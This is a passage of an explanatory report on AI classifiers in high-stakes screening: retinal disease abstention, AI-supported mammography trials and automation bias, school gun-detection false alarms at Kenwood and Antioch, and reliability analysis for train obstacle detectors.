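| | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.95 |
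|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 94% | 81% |
| Misses (ill, told "healthy") | 14 | 4 |
| Needless referrals (healthy, told "disease") | 5 | 1 |
| Selective error rate | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Abstentions | 60 | 190 |
| Abstentions who have the disease | 30 | 66 |
| Abstentions who are healthy | 30 | 124 |

The higher threshold cuts the misses from 14 to 4, but someone still has to assess the patients the model abstains on. If the clinic sends all of them to a specialist, the number of healthy people who make the trip rises from 35 to 125. Whether 10 fewer misses justify 90 more needless visits depends on how far patients have to travel and how busy the specialist is.

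The higher threshold can leave more disease undetected. Suppose everyone told they have the disease sees a specialist, but only half of those who get no answer do. At a threshold of 0.80, 14 + 15 = 29 people with the disease go undetected. At 0.95, 4 + 33 = 37 do, because the model abstains on many more of the people who are ill. In this example, the higher threshold finds more disease only if more than about 72% of the patients without an answer see the specialist.

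Most retinal systems abstain when the photograph is poor rather than when the model's confidence is low. The two rules catch different problems, because a sharp photograph can show an ambiguous spot and a blurred one can still show obvious bleeding. Brant and colleagues write that Google set its quality threshold high to protect accuracy, and that each institution could in principle choose its own. Other developers use the model's uncertainty. *Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for diabetic macular edema detection* (Xi, 2026) describes a model for OCT scans that passes uncertain cases to specialists. Its sensitivity and specificity were above 90% in a real screening programme.

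### Why the task suits a classifier

Retinal screening avoids many of the difficulties of self-driving cars. The clinic chooses the camera, and the software can request another picture if the first is poor. The software checks for one disease, whose signs doctors have known for more than a century. It also makes one decision per visit rather than many per second, so a higher error rate per decision is acceptable.

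The disease also progresses slowly. Even when the most advanced type is severe and untreated, about half of affected eyes go blind within five years, so a patient the software misses at a moderate stage will often have another chance at the next screening. But the two screenings are not independent. In a Thai study of two successive rounds, cited by Brant and colleagues, sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 95.0% in the first round and 90.1% in the second, perhaps because the first had already found the easier cases.

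Screening software also compares well with present care, because many patients otherwise get no eye examination. Retinal Physician cites a randomised trial in young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening at the clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. Even a perfectly accurate doctor could have found disease only in that 22%. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) points out that most studies measure accuracy rather than patient outcomes, so it is less certain whether screening by software saves people's sight. Patients benefit only if a specialist has time to treat them after screening.

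Clinics also have to keep checking the software, because a new camera or a software update can lower its accuracy. This checking is slow because the Indian sample contained only 146 severe cases from about four and a half years, or about eight per quarter. If sensitivity fell from 97% to 85%, there would still be about a 27% chance (0.85⁸) that the software missed none of a quarter's eight cases. Also testing the software on known severe cases from an archive would reveal a faulty update sooner, but not a change in the patients or in how nurses take the pictures.

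Screening only for diabetic eye disease makes the task manageable but leaves out other eye diseases. In the IDx-DR trial, the expert readers noticed 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag 6 of them. It also did not flag 13 of 26 patients with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. The software was not designed to find either condition, so these cases don't lower its measured sensitivity. But a patient told that the test found nothing may reasonably think that both eyes are healthy and skip a full examination.

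Clinics therefore need to tell patients which disease the software screens for, and that a clear result doesn't replace other eye care. They also need to keep some patients out of automated screening. The IDx-DR trial excluded people with lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, so the trial's results don't apply to them. Patients with those symptoms should see an eye doctor regardless of any screening result.

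## Breast cancer screening with AI and radiologists

Retinal screening software can refer or clear a patient without a doctor looking at the photographs, but in breast screening a radiologist still reads the mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram separately, even though radiologists are scarce and fewer than 1% of mammograms show signs of cancer. Software can reduce this work and point out suspicious areas. The benefit depends on how radiologists respond to it, so researchers have tested radiologists and software together on hundreds of thousands of women.

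### The Swedish trial

The largest randomised test so far is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. The analysis excluded 19 women. The median age was about 54.

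In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

| | AI group | Control group |
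|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, a rise of 29% (uncertainty range 9% to 51%). They did 44% fewer readings and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. The team had checked the results after the first 80,033 women to make sure detection had not fallen.

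### Cancers that appear between screenings

A detection rate counts only the cancers that someone found. Two clinics could each find five cancers per 1,000 women even if one missed one cancer per 1,000 and the other missed four. Many missed cancers grow and cause symptoms before the next screening. Doctors call a cancer diagnosed between screenings an interval cancer. Because MASAI assigned women at random, its two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, so a higher rate of interval cancers in the AI group would have suggested that its radiologists were missing more.

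The final results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 1.18. The team had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening "non-inferior" if the data ruled out a rate more than 20% higher than the control group's, and the upper end of the range just meets that condition. The result doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the range includes 1, which would mean no difference, and the trial was too small to show a reduction of this size.

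The AI group had fewer of the more dangerous interval cancers. It had 75 invasive ones, against 89 in the group without AI, and 43 against 59 of the types other than luminal A, which usually grows slowest. Sensitivity also rose most in women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are hardest to read. It was 71.1% with AI and 60% without (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*).

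Better reading can't prevent all interval cancers, since some aren't visible at the time of screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). If the same share applied to MASAI's control group, about 29 of its 93 interval cancers would have been visible at screening. A reduction of 11 would then be a large part of what better reading could achieve.

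### Testing radiologists and software together

Developers can measure software on old mammograms, but that doesn't show how many cancers a radiologist will find with its help. Let a be the share of cancers that the software flags, r₁ the share of flagged cancers that the radiologist reports, and r₀ the share of unflagged cancers that the radiologist reports. The sensitivity of the two together is

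a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀.

Only a can be measured from an archive, because r₁ and r₀ depend on how much the radiologist trusts the software. With a = 0.9, r₁ = 0.9 and r₀ = 0.7, the combined sensitivity is 88%. If radiologists search less carefully when they see no mark, and r₀ falls to 0.4, the combined sensitivity drops to 85%. A randomised trial measures combined performance directly, without anyone having to predict r₁ or r₀. Its result includes any harm from misplaced trust as well as the benefit from better detection.

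Studies of archived images have to assume how radiologists would respond to AI. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* simulates five ways of using AI on Australian mammograms, including how automation bias could change the results. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* describes a British analysis of about 116,000 old scans, which estimated that replacing the second reader with AI would raise detection from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women. But clinics never recalled the women whom only the AI would have flagged, so researchers can't be sure how many of them had cancer or whether radiologists would have agreed to recall them.

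### Routine use in Germany

A larger study, PRAIM, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared mammograms for which at least one of the two radiologists used AI support with mammograms for which neither did. Some of the authors work for Vara, which makes the software.

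Vara's software tagged 57% of mammograms as "normal" and applied a "safety net" to the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. After statistical correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a rise of 17.6%. They also recalled slightly fewer women when using AI.

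That correction matters because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. They could see the "normal" tags in their worklist, and some read the tagged mammograms in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the AI group received easier cases. Before the correction, radiologists found only 8% more cancers with AI and recalled 16% more women.

Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to mammograms that could easily have gone into either group. Suppose a pair of radiologists uses AI to read 80 of every 100 mammograms that the software tags as normal. Each of those 80 gets a weight of 0.2 and each of the other 20 gets a weight of 0.8, so each set has a total weight of 16. This balances the groups on the factors the researchers recorded, which were the pair of radiologists and whether the software tagged the image as normal. It can't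 balance them on anything else that influenced the choice to use AI, such as how worrying an untagged image looked.

The PRAIM team tested the correction by applying it to a fake intervention that should have had no effect. The estimated effect was reassuringly close to zero, at 0.8%, but its uncertainty range ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a hidden bias of several percent is still possible. PRAIM is therefore weaker evidence than MASAI that AI causes radiologists to find more cancers. It is better evidence that AI support can work outside one region and one set of equipment, because it covered 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers, and Vara updated its AI models three times during the study.

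### Would the extra cancers have caused harm?

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms in a woman's lifetime. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery or radiotherapy that does not help her. Overdiagnosis is the main objection to counting every extra detection as a gain.

MASAI's results are compatible with substantial overdiagnosis. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Over the whole period, the AI group had 420 cancers and the control group had 355, although the groups should have been alike. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Most of the 65 additional cancers therefore probably either would have been found at a later screening or would never have caused harm.

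Overdiagnosis also inflates sensitivity, because each harmless cancer found counts as a correct detection. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, excluding them would put the AI group's sensitivity at 273 / (273 + 82) ≈ 77%, only about three percentage points above the control group's.

An expert panel argues in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the extra detections are a real benefit, since most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. But a harmless cancer would also tend to be small and contained, which weakens this argument. The cancer types are more informative, since 21 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of the faster-growing types, and the AI group later had fewer interval cancers of those types.

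Radiologists in the AI group also found more in situ cancers (68 against 45), which are abnormal cells that have not spread into the surrounding tissue. About half of the additional ones were high-grade, which are more likely to become invasive. In PRAIM, the German study, radiologists using AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women. In situ cancers made up 0.6 of that increase, and the increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a bigger worry in PRAIM.

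Following both groups through later screenings could help show whether AI found the extra cancers earlier or found cancers that would never have caused harm. If AI only brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the control group in later rounds. If the excess remains, many of the extra cancers were probably harmless. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the published MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

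### When the software is wrong

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists thought was from an AI but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

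| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show how much harm automation bias does in a clinic. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a real system would be, and no patient depended on the answers. The radiologists also never read the images without suggestions, so the drop combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

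*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial AI system with ten British screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again with it six weeks later. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they paused on these images less often. For the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, they did better with AI than without.

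Experience seems to protect readers better against false AI marks than against missing ones. The brain-scan study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* fits this pattern, since false marks swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. A radiologist can look at a marked spot and reject it, but has no particular place to check when the AI leaves an image unmarked.

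The same habit can also help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they found cancer more accurately. Looking less at unmarked areas saves time, but radiologists can miss cancers that the software didn't mark. MASAI's results include both effects and were favourable overall.

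A trial of a single screening round can't show whether radiologists lose skill over years of using AI. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found adenomas fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. Differences in patients or season may explain part of the fall, and nobody knows whether it lasted. But if radiologists lose skill in the same way, they will be less able to take over when the software breaks down. Those who train with AI from the start may never acquire the skill that radiologists in the MASAI trial had.

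### Checking answers that are nearly always right

PRAIM's figures give some idea of how well radiologists check software that is nearly always right. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms that the software had tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700. A radiologist who read 100 of these a day would find a cancer roughly every 77 working days. The median reading time for these mammograms was 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a normal tag nor a safety-net alert.

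Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, noted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss a disease more often as it becomes rarer. PRAIM may show this effect. Radiologists in the control group found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that had the same tag but were read with it hidden or ignored, or about one in 4,300. At that rate, the AI group would have found 36 instead of 20. The numbers are small, and radiologists may have moved the more worrying images to their usual software, so this is only weak evidence that the tag made them less careful.

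At the average of 39 seconds per image, one radiologist's reading of the "normal" mammograms took about 84 hours for each cancer found, compared with just over one hour for the other mammograms. Reading the "normal" mammograms also led to 1,905 recalls, and 1,885 of those women had no cancer.

A human check works better if the radiologist judges the mammogram before seeing the software's answer, as with Vara's safety net. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, so they evidently weren't just following the software. These second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses, but nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the rejected alerts. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists other possible safeguards, such as showing the software's confidence scores, which would help only if they are calibrated. Clinics could also mix known cancers into the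 images tagged as normal to test whether radiologists still find them.

### Other clinics, newer software and no reader

MASAI tested one AI program with one manufacturer's mammography machines in one part of Sweden, and did not record race or ethnicity. Its results may not carry over to other populations, just as the results of X-ray models may not carry over to new hospitals. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a system that replaces the second reading would save no work there. Results also depend on how a clinic uses the software. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI raised detection by only 4%.

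Developers also update software faster than trials can evaluate it. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and a newer version was available by the time the final results appeared. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the two on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score barely changed, from 45% to 44.5%, so the update mainly improved detection of cancers that radiologists already find.

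An update could also make the software worse, and radiologists who have learned to trust it might not notice. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each clinic regularly test its software on a separate set of local images. These tests would reveal a change in the software, but finding out how radiologists respond to that change requires new readings from them.

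Britain began a still larger trial, called EDITH, in November 2026. It will run for three years and include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites (Zhang, 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*). The results should show whether AI support works in a different national programme.

EDITH keeps at least one radiologist on every image, so it won't test screening with no human reader. Eisemann and colleagues simulated having no radiologist read the mammograms tagged as normal. Detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls were 15% lower, and radiologists had 57% fewer mammograms to read. But the simulation includes only cancers that someone found at screening, and PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers. The risk of missing cancers also depends on the cutoff. Vara tagged as normal about 1% of the cancers that radiologists found in the AI group, but about 13% of the cancers they found in the Norwegian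 data scored below 10 on the version of Transpara used in MASAI. A clinic that stopped reading every mammogram below that score could therefore miss many cancers that a single radiologist now catches.

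## Gun detection on school security cameras

A few women in every thousand screened for breast cancer have it, but a school's security cameras may run for years without filming a gun. Almost every alarm from gun-detection software will therefore be false, even if the software is very good. Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells schools software that works with their existing cameras. In October 2025, the software flagged a teenager with a bag of crisps in Baltimore County, Maryland, and armed police handcuffed him. Nine months earlier, the company's system had raised no alarm before a fatal shooting at a school in Nashville, Tennessee.

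### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends, eating Doritos after football practice, when Omnilert's gun detection software flagged something in his hand. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that, according to a lawsuit the four later filed, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%, and Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the alert and passed it on. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

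| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's alert reaches the district |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because school is over |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

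According to the complaint, as described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars and eight officers came, several with guns drawn. The officers handcuffed and searched all four boys and found no weapon.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The principal noticed the cancellation message only after police had cleared the school grounds. The investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook it. Under the district's rules, principals received alerts for information only, and the safety office decided whether to call the police. The district said it had trained administrators in person but had no attendance records to prove it.

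Omnilert and the district both said at first that the technology had worked as intended. This is true in a narrow sense of the software, which is meant to flag anything that looks like a gun and leave the decision to people. But Omnilert also sells the first human review, and its reviewers let the alert through. Only the district's reviewers judged the alert correctly, and their decision had no effect because of the principal's call.

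A company spokesperson blamed the way the bag was lit and other problems with the image, while the Inspector General pointed to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Both explanations are plausible, and engineers could test them by running the software on the same video with the bag edited out.

The investigators found no racial bias, reasoning that the software looks at objects and doesn't consider race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather disagrees with the finding. The investigators' reasoning is weak because a network can make more errors for one group without receiving race as an input, as some chest X-ray models do. Settling the question would require comparing false alarm rates between groups of students. The grandfather also doubts that the principal would have called the police about white students, which can't be settled by studying the software.

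### No alarm at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old student and then himself. Omnilert's gun detection software, which the city's school district had bought for about $1 million, was running in the school.

The district and the company explain the missing alarm differently. A district spokesman said the gunman was too far from the camera, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert says no camera running its software could see the gun. In a statement published with WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the company says the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of these was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. The same camera later triggered an alert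 when police arrived with guns drawn. The alert shows that the system was on and could recognise a gun, but not that it would have recognised a pistol at the gunman's distance.

If the district is right, the detector missed a gun that was in the picture. Distance makes such a miss likely because a far-off pistol covers very few pixels. Suppose a camera has a 90-degree view and takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide. At 10 metres, the picture covers a width of 20 metres, so an 18-centimetre pistol is about 17 pixels long, and at 30 metres it is about 6. If Omnilert is right, even a perfect classifier would have raised no alarm.

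For a school, the useful number is the chance of an alarm before the first shot:

v × c × s,

where v is the chance that the attacker shows the gun early enough, c the chance that a camera running the software then has it in view, and s the detector's sensitivity. If half of attackers show the gun in time, a quarter of the cameras run the software, and the detector finds 95% of the guns in view, the result is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 12%. A vendor's laboratory test measures only the 95%.

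A student wounded at Antioch sued Omnilert in May 2026. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports that he alleges the company removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website after the shooting and added a warning about false alerts. Nashville has since put the software on more cameras and installed walk-through scanners from another company, Evolv.

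### One real alarm in a thousand

The base rate is how often the thing being looked for occurs among the cases examined. Suppose a district has 1,000 cameras, one real gun appears in front of them each year, and each camera raises one false alarm a year. If the software detects the gun, the district receives 1,001 alarms and one of them is real, or about 0.1%. In general,

share of alarms that are real = s × G / (s × G + F),

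where G is the number of guns that come into view, F the number of false alarms, and s again the sensitivity. With one gun a year, raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% barely changes the result. Reducing the false alarms changes it a lot.

The table compares two ways of doing that. One is software with better specificity, which raises a tenth as many false alarms. The other is a human reviewer who forwards 95% of the alerts for real guns and only 1% of the false alarms.

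| | False alarms a year | Real alarms a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Better software | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Original software and a reviewer | 10 | 0.95 | 9% |
| Better software and a reviewer | 1 | 0.95 | 49% |

Even with both improvements, about half of the alarms that reach the police are false, and the reviewer dismisses one in 20 real guns. A second reviewer would help less than the first, because the remaining false alarms come from the objects that look most like guns. Reviewers may also trust the software too much, as radiologists sometimes do with theirs.

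A vendor's claim of "99.9% accuracy" means little without these numbers. If the software checks one frame a second, 1,000 cameras produce about 31.5 billion frames a year. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would flag 31.5 million. The software in the example, which raises one false alarm per camera a year, is right on 99.999997% of frames without a gun. If the vendor instead measured its 99.9% on short clips of people holding things, the number of false alarms depends on how often people hold things in front of the cameras. A buyer needs to know the number of false alarms per camera per year, measured in schools.

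The 90% probability in the Kenwood lawsuit has the same problem. If developers had calibrated the scores on test images, half of which showed guns, a score of 0.9 would mean odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a gun. But if only one in 1,000 suspicious objects in a school is a gun, the same score would mean odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

Baltimore County's figures resemble the example. Matthews reports that, according to the Inspector General, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts then sent to the district, from November 2023 to November 2025, required a call to the police. That means fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects required a call.

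The students conclude in their lawsuit that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. That figure is too high, because some alerts showed replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look. But it is about right for deciding when to send armed officers.

The Baltimore Banner reports only that staff received "thousands" of alerts. If they received 3,000 over the two years, the software would have flagged about 75,000 objects, or four a year for each of the 9,500 cameras that the Inspector General counted. Each of the district's 165 schools would have had about nine alerts a year.

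### The case for the software and the evidence

Vendors argue that most schools look at their camera recordings only after an emergency, when it is too late to help. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told CNN that the software detects a visible gun in less than a second and sends a picture and a short video to a human reviewer. He said an emergency response begins within 20 seconds in most cases (Musa, in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*). The police also learn which camera recorded the gun. The extra cost is low because schools already have the cameras. Baltimore County budgeted $560,000 a year for the monitoring service, or about $5 per student.

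This argument is strongest for an attacker who walks in with a gun in plain view. The Nashville district's spokesman said the software would have raised the alarm at the city's Covenant School, where an intruder killed six people in 2023. Even half a minute's warning could let teachers lock their doors. The 20 seconds may not include a district's own checks, though, which took another minute or two at Kenwood.

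There is little independent evidence that the software prevents shootings. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union and Marc Zimmerman, who studies firearm injuries at the University of Michigan, both told CNN that no data show it does. Marlow put the chance that it would prevent one at "zero", because attackers usually hide the gun until just before they use it. That seems too strong, since some attackers carry their guns openly. Zimmerman saw no reason not to use such technology if a school can afford it, but that doesn't account for the harm from false alarms.

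The number of guns a system detects is hard to interpret without the number it misses. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose AI system identified six real firearms. This shows that such systems can find guns, but the sensitivity would be 100% if there were six guns to find and 30% if there were 20. The Inspector General's figures have the same gap because they cover alerts and exclude guns that triggered none.

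Schools continue to report both false alarms and missed guns. Baltimore County had another false alarm within weeks, at Parkville High School, according to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security* (2025). In October 2026, the school district in Kalamazoo, Michigan, said its weapon detection system had not gone off when a student brought in a loaded gun (Escalante and White, 2026, *Kalamazoo Public Schools*). A Pennsylvania high school switched off a detector that kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). That detector used Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras, but the low base rate of guns causes the same problem for any sensor.

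A district can measure sensitivity by having staff carry replica guns past the cameras when the building is empty, at different distances and in different light. By the 3/n rule, 60 passes without a miss would show that the miss rate is below about 5% under those conditions. The test would also reveal areas that no camera covers, and might have exposed the gap in Antioch's cafeteria.

### Responding to an alarm that is probably false

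If police went to every alarm in the worked example, armed officers would arrive at a school nearly three times a day, and all but one visit a year would be for a false alarm. Students would repeatedly face drawn guns, and officers would come to expect false alarms, even when the alarm was real.

A detector with this many false alarms is acceptable only if the first response does little harm when the alarm is false. The school can lock its outer doors while someone checks the live video, and should call armed police only if that person confirms a gun.

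Baltimore County's procedure already required this, but too many people could bypass it. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Suppose each recipient of a cancelled alert has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the cancellation and starting a police response. Across 3,000 cancelled alerts, 15 recipients would cause 4.5 needless responses on average, while three recipients would cause about one. The Inspector General recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Training is probably the weakest of these measures because it depends on people remembering the rules under stress.

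The officers also received worse information than the reviewers had, because an alert that three people had already cancelled reached them as a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The Inspector General found that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, in *Omnilert*, recommends that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. A check at 7:17 would have shown that the alert had been cancelled 11 minutes earlier. The committee also wants officers to know when a call began with an AI alert, and not to treat the alert alone as grounds for a search. It represents the four students, but its proposals are sensible whoever wins the case.

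When the gun is real, a review like Kenwood's would delay the police by a minute or two. At Kenwood, they took another six minutes to arrive after the principal's call. The delay matters, but the school can lock its doors during the review, and anyone who hears gunshots or sees a gun in person can report it immediately.

Baltimore County says it retrained its administrators in November 2025 and will adopt the Inspector General's recommendations. The students sued in November 2026, asking for damages and a court order barring the county from using the software until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts and passing on cancellations. The district still stands by the system, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

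## Obstacle detection for trains and runway detection for aircraft

Makers of trains and aircraft have to show that a safety function fails less often than a stated rate before anyone relies on it, whereas a school district can buy gun detection software without anyone proving how often it fails. Neural networks on their own fail far more often than those rates allow, so rail and aviation researchers have looked for ways to build a sufficiently reliable system around them.

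### One missed obstacle in 830,000

Signalling keeps trains apart, so the obstacle detector on a driverless train looks for things that shouldn't be on the track, such as people, fallen trees and cars stuck on level crossings. It needs a much longer range than a car's detector because a freight train travelling at 120 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 800 metres to stop.

A tolerable hazard rate is the highest acceptable rate of dangerous failures for one function. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) allow an obstacle detector to report a clear track when there is an obstacle at most once in 10 million hours. This is the limit for SIL 3, and they consider it strict enough because a freight train puts fewer people at risk than a passenger train. European railway standards did not yet give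 a figure for driverless trains, so they relied on earlier studies and expected the official limit to be no stricter.

Converting the hourly limit into a miss rate per obstacle requires an assumption about how often obstacles appear. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that a train meets an obstacle, or conditions that spoil the detector's images, twice a day. To stay within the limit, the detector may then miss at most 12 × 10⁻⁷ of these cases, or about one in 830,000. From published results, they conclude that no single camera channel, with or without a neural network, yet misses fewer than one in 50. By the 3/n rule, proving the required rate directly would take 2.5 million independent obstacles without a miss.

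### Looking for obstacles that the tests left out

The team instead estimates the error rate of each channel and calculates the rate for the whole system. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, add two probabilities for each network:

chance of a dangerous miss ≤ p + pᵤ,

where p is the measured miss rate and pᵤ is the chance that an obstacle belongs to a class the tests never covered. They assume that the network would miss every obstacle in such a class.

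The classes come from the network's own calculations. Roughly, two images belong to the same class if one could gradually turn into the other without changing the network's answer at any point. A network may process a car seen from the front quite differently from one seen from the side, even though a person would put all cars in one class.

The test for overlooked classes uses the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone has to buy to get every card in a set. If class i makes up a share pᵢ of obstacles and there are k classes, the average number of random images needed to see every class at least once is

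∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × (1 − e^(−p₂x)) × … × (1 − e^(−pₖx))] dx.

If 100 obstacle classes are equally common, it takes 519 images on average to see each one at least once. If one class makes up only one obstacle in 10,000, the average is at least 10,000 images. The researchers add an imaginary undiscovered class with share pᵤ, calculate how many images would almost certainly include it, and test that many. If every obstacle in those images fits a known class, any class they have overlooked is probably rarer than pᵤ.

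This works only if the images are a random sample of what trains meet. In 2023 no public collection of railway obstacle images existed, and Peleska and colleagues had tried their class-finding method only on handwritten digits. The 4% miss rate per channel in their worked example is therefore an assumption.

### Six channels and a shared cause

In this design, the train carries three modules, each with two channels. Each channel has its own camera and processor. One channel uses a neural network, and the other uses conventional image processing or a differently trained network. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. The train therefore misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

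How much this helps depends on whether the channels miss the same obstacles. Two channels that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 together miss one in a million if their errors are independent. Now suppose that a share β of each channel's misses has a cause that affects both, such as a dark object at dusk. The joint miss rate is

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, this is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about one in 20,000. The shared cause accounts for 98% of the remaining misses, so a third channel with the same weakness would hardly help.

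The table applies this to the train, with the assumed miss rate of 4% per channel and one obstacle every 12 hours. The last column assumes that 5% of each channel's misses affect all the channels.

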